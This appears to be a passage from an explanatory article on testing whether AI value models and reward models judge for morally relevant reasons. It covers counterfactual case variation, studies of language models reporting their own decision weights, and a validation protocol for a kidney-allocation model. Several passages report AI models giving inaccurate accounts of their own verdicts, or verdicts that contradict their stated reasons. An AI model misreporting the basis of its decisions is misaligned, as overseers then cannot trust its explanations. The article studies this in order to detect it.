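That caveat limits what these scores can prove. The experts' explanations have the usual weaknesses of retrospective reports. A model could learn to reproduce these explanations while its verdict still depended on length. It would then repeat people's confabulations and also give a false account of its own verdict. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. A model that gives bad reasons is therefore suspect, but we can't tell from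 its reasons what produced its verdict, even if they are good.

### Changing what should matter and what should not

To find out what a verdict depends on, a researcher has to change the case. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed doing this for moral questions. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. They argue that existing tests don't establish competence, and say it should be established before a system is used for tasks such as organ allocation.

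They propose writing new questions, since models may have memorised the published ones, and varying each in ways that should and shouldn't matter. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent system's answer should change when the party is mentioned. It should stay the same whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. They also raise a problem that no test can solve, since cultures disagree about some of what is relevant. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise object that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

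Reward-model researchers already run the half of this test that concerns irrelevant changes. The method in *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its tone, length or formatting while keeping its content, and leaves the rejected answer alone. It then compares the lead before and after:

lead = score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer

If the lead falls from 1.2 to 0.9, style contributed a little. If it falls below zero, the preference has flipped, so style had determined the original preference.

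*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that very subtle changes to the labels in a prompt could alter a language model's apparent moral preferences. The form of the question also matters. In an example from *STONIC* (2026), a language model rated one response highest, chose another when it had to pick between two, and then wrote about a third consideration in its own answer. A test result therefore applies to the format in which the researcher obtained it.

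Models should be tested on relevant changes in combination as well as one at a time. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. In nine pairs only one feature differed. The models mostly agreed with the human majority on age and drinking, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents. When only the number of dependents differed, GPT-4o favoured patients with more, as people did, but it departed from people's choices when age or drinking differed too. Testing one feature at a time would have missed this departure. The models also showed less disagreement than people did. People chose against the majority in 17% of their answers, while the models did so in between 0.2% and 6% of theirs.

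### Language models' reports of their own weights

If a value model is built from a language model, we could also simply ask it what it responds to. *Worth the Weight* offers some evidence that its answers could be accurate. GPT-4o's reported weights matched its choices between homes less well than people's matched theirs, but three newer models, including GPT-5, were at least as accurate as people. However, a model could do well on this test without any access to its own workings. Most people want a cheap home in a good area, and a model that has learned this might use it both to choose and to describe its choices.

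Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, removed that possibility by giving models preferences that no one would guess. (One of them, Adam Morris, also led the study of how people choose homes and films.) The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. For each character they drew five attribute weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.
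2. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The choices followed the weights exactly, but the weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
3. They had the models make new choices for each character and fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 and .87, so the training had mostly worked.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models couldn't look back at their choices and work out the answer.

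The models' reports correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini. Before this training, the models' reports correlated with the same weights at only .10 and −.01, so the accuracy didn't come from general knowledge about flats or Macbeth.

Next, the researchers showed the trained models correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. By a standard approximation, a correlation of .54 means that a report puts two attributes in the right order about 68% of the time, and .74 means about 77%. The models also became better at reporting the weights they used for 100 new characters, whose preferences nobody had trained into them, with correlations rising from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. This result is harder to interpret, because a model can use common sense about a new character both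 when choosing and when reporting.

### Why people cannot take so strict a test

In studies of people, nobody knows the true weights, so a report and a fitted model can agree and both be wrong. Plunkett and colleagues chose the weights and the rule themselves, so they could check that the fitted weights were close to the true ones before comparing them with the reports.

Random weights also make a paid observer unnecessary, because common knowledge is almost no help in guessing them, as the original models' reports confirm. A researcher can also question a language model in a new conversation, with no record of what it chose. Someone could teach a volunteer random weights by example, but her own tastes would influence her choices, she would remember some of those choices, and nobody could compare her with an untaught copy of herself.

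The test is strict only about whether a model can report its weights. Every character chose by adding up weighted attributes, so the results don't show whether a model could report using a list or a threshold, the kinds of rules for which people's reports are weakest. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose like Macbeth might separately have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes, so its description might not depend on the process that produces its choices.

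*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) looked for that connection inside the network. The researchers repeated the training with Qwen3, a family of models whose internal weights are public, and tested the largest at different points in training. At an early point, its choices correlated with the intended weights at .82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only .25. Later the figures were .92 and .83, although the researchers never trained it to report. The model therefore made good choices well before it gave accurate reports. Two of the smaller models chose well, but their final reports correlated negatively with their choices.

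The researchers then trained 32 pairs of small add-on networks, each pair on the choices of a single new character. One network in each pair was attached to the early version of the model and the other to the late version. Both chose well, but only the one on the late version reported accurately. For each add-on, they estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns of contribution averaged .34 for the add-ons that reported accurately and .08 for those that didn't, where 1 means the patterns are identical.

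They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the add-on's effect. This is direct evidence that choosing and reporting used some of the same parts. No study of people's reports has been able to show this. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can't certify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true for unrelated reasons.

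Another worry is that a model trained to explain itself will recite the explanations it saw in training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained language models to explain the predictions of similar models. The trained models' explanations often fitted their own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the models they had learned from. When other training changed their behaviour, their explanations changed with it. This happened only if the explanations used in training stayed close enough to the trained model's actual behaviour.

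A language model's account of its decisions can therefore contain information about its weights, and training can make the account more accurate. But nobody knows the true weights of a value model learned from human judgments, so researchers still have to check its account against its verdicts. The account is most useful for deciding what to check. If a kidney model's account includes giving credit for "a thorough note", researchers can test this with cases that vary how thorough the note is.

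### A protocol for a kidney value model

Suppose the hospital wants a model that scores patients from written notes as its committee member would. Researchers first have her think aloud as she chooses between the patients in about 20 pairs, then have her judge about 300 more pairs silently over several sessions. They vary the length and tone of the notes independently of the facts, so that neither stands in for the facts in the training data. They also repeat some pairs to measure her consistency, and let her mark a pair as undecided.

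They also collect several reports from her, each for a limited purpose.

| Report | When | Use it to | Do not use it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud report | first 20 pairs | find features or thresholds the model may lack | show that she ignored a feature |
| Ratings of attribute weights | after each session | choose which features to test most; notice changes | show how she combines features |
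| Her rule in her own words | after the last session | build a rival model | confirm the value model |
| What should and should not count | after the last session | decide which features are shortcuts | describe how she chose |
| Choice between the model's summary and a foil | last | learn whether she accepts the policy | show that the model follows it |

The fourth report has an authority that the others lack, because whether the tone of a note is a shortcut or a legitimate consideration depends on what she wants from the model, and we can't determine that from her choices. If a warm tone sways her but she says it shouldn't, a model that copies the effect will serve her worse, even though it will predict her choices better.

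The researchers then stop changing the model, write down its predictions for a set of new cases, and have her answer those cases before she sees the predictions. The new cases decide whether the model passes. They should include:

- Separated pairs. In 40 pairs the patient with more dependents has the longer note, and in another 40 the shorter one.
- Rewritten notes. The facts stay the same while the length, tone, order and labels change.
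- Relevant changes. One fact changes at a time, then several change together. Without these cases, a model that ignored nearly everything could pass the test of rewritten notes.
- Unfamiliar patients. Some have more dependents or longer waits than anyone in the training data.
- Diagnostic pairs. These set the model against the rule she stated and against other combination rules, and they are the only cases here that bear directly on whether it follows her steps.

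Before using the separated pairs, the researchers can borrow a check from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026). They train a simple program to predict her choices from style alone, using features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. If the program does better than chance across the 80 pairs, style still predicts her choices and the notes need rewriting.

The 40 pairs in which length and dependents conflict matter most. The researchers might require the model to match her on at least 28 of them. If her answers are independent, a model that matches her 85% of the time on such pairs will pass more than 99% of the time, while one that matches her half the time, because it splits its weight between dependents and length, will pass less than 1% of the time. The threshold has to allow for her inconsistency. If she gives the same answer both times on 82% of repeated pairs, each answer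 is her usual one about 90% of the time, so even a perfect model would match only about 90% of her answers.

For the rewritten notes, the researchers count how often the model's choice flips. They show her some of the same rewrites, mixed in with exact repeats. If she changes her answer on 18% of the repeats and 19% of the rewrites, style has little effect on her, and a model that flips on 15% of the rewrites has learned it from somewhere else. (The model gives identical notes identical scores, so it has no wavering to subtract.)

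The last test checks what the value model rewards when someone is trying to score well, as Lamparth and colleagues advise. Doctors who learn which notes succeed may start writing that way. The researchers can have two language models each write 16 versions of every note with the same facts, then pick the version that scores highest. If the winning versions are consistently longer, more confident or more emotional than the rest, the value model still relies on a shortcut, even if it passed every other test.

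If the model fails the separated pairs, her approval of its summary shouldn't override that failure. If it passes but she rejects the summary, the hospital should ask her what is wrong. If she says the model ignores how long people have waited, the researchers can test this with new pairs that differ in waiting time. After any retraining, they should test the model on new cases that also vary features nobody suspected the first time, because a model corrected for relying on length may now rely on tone.
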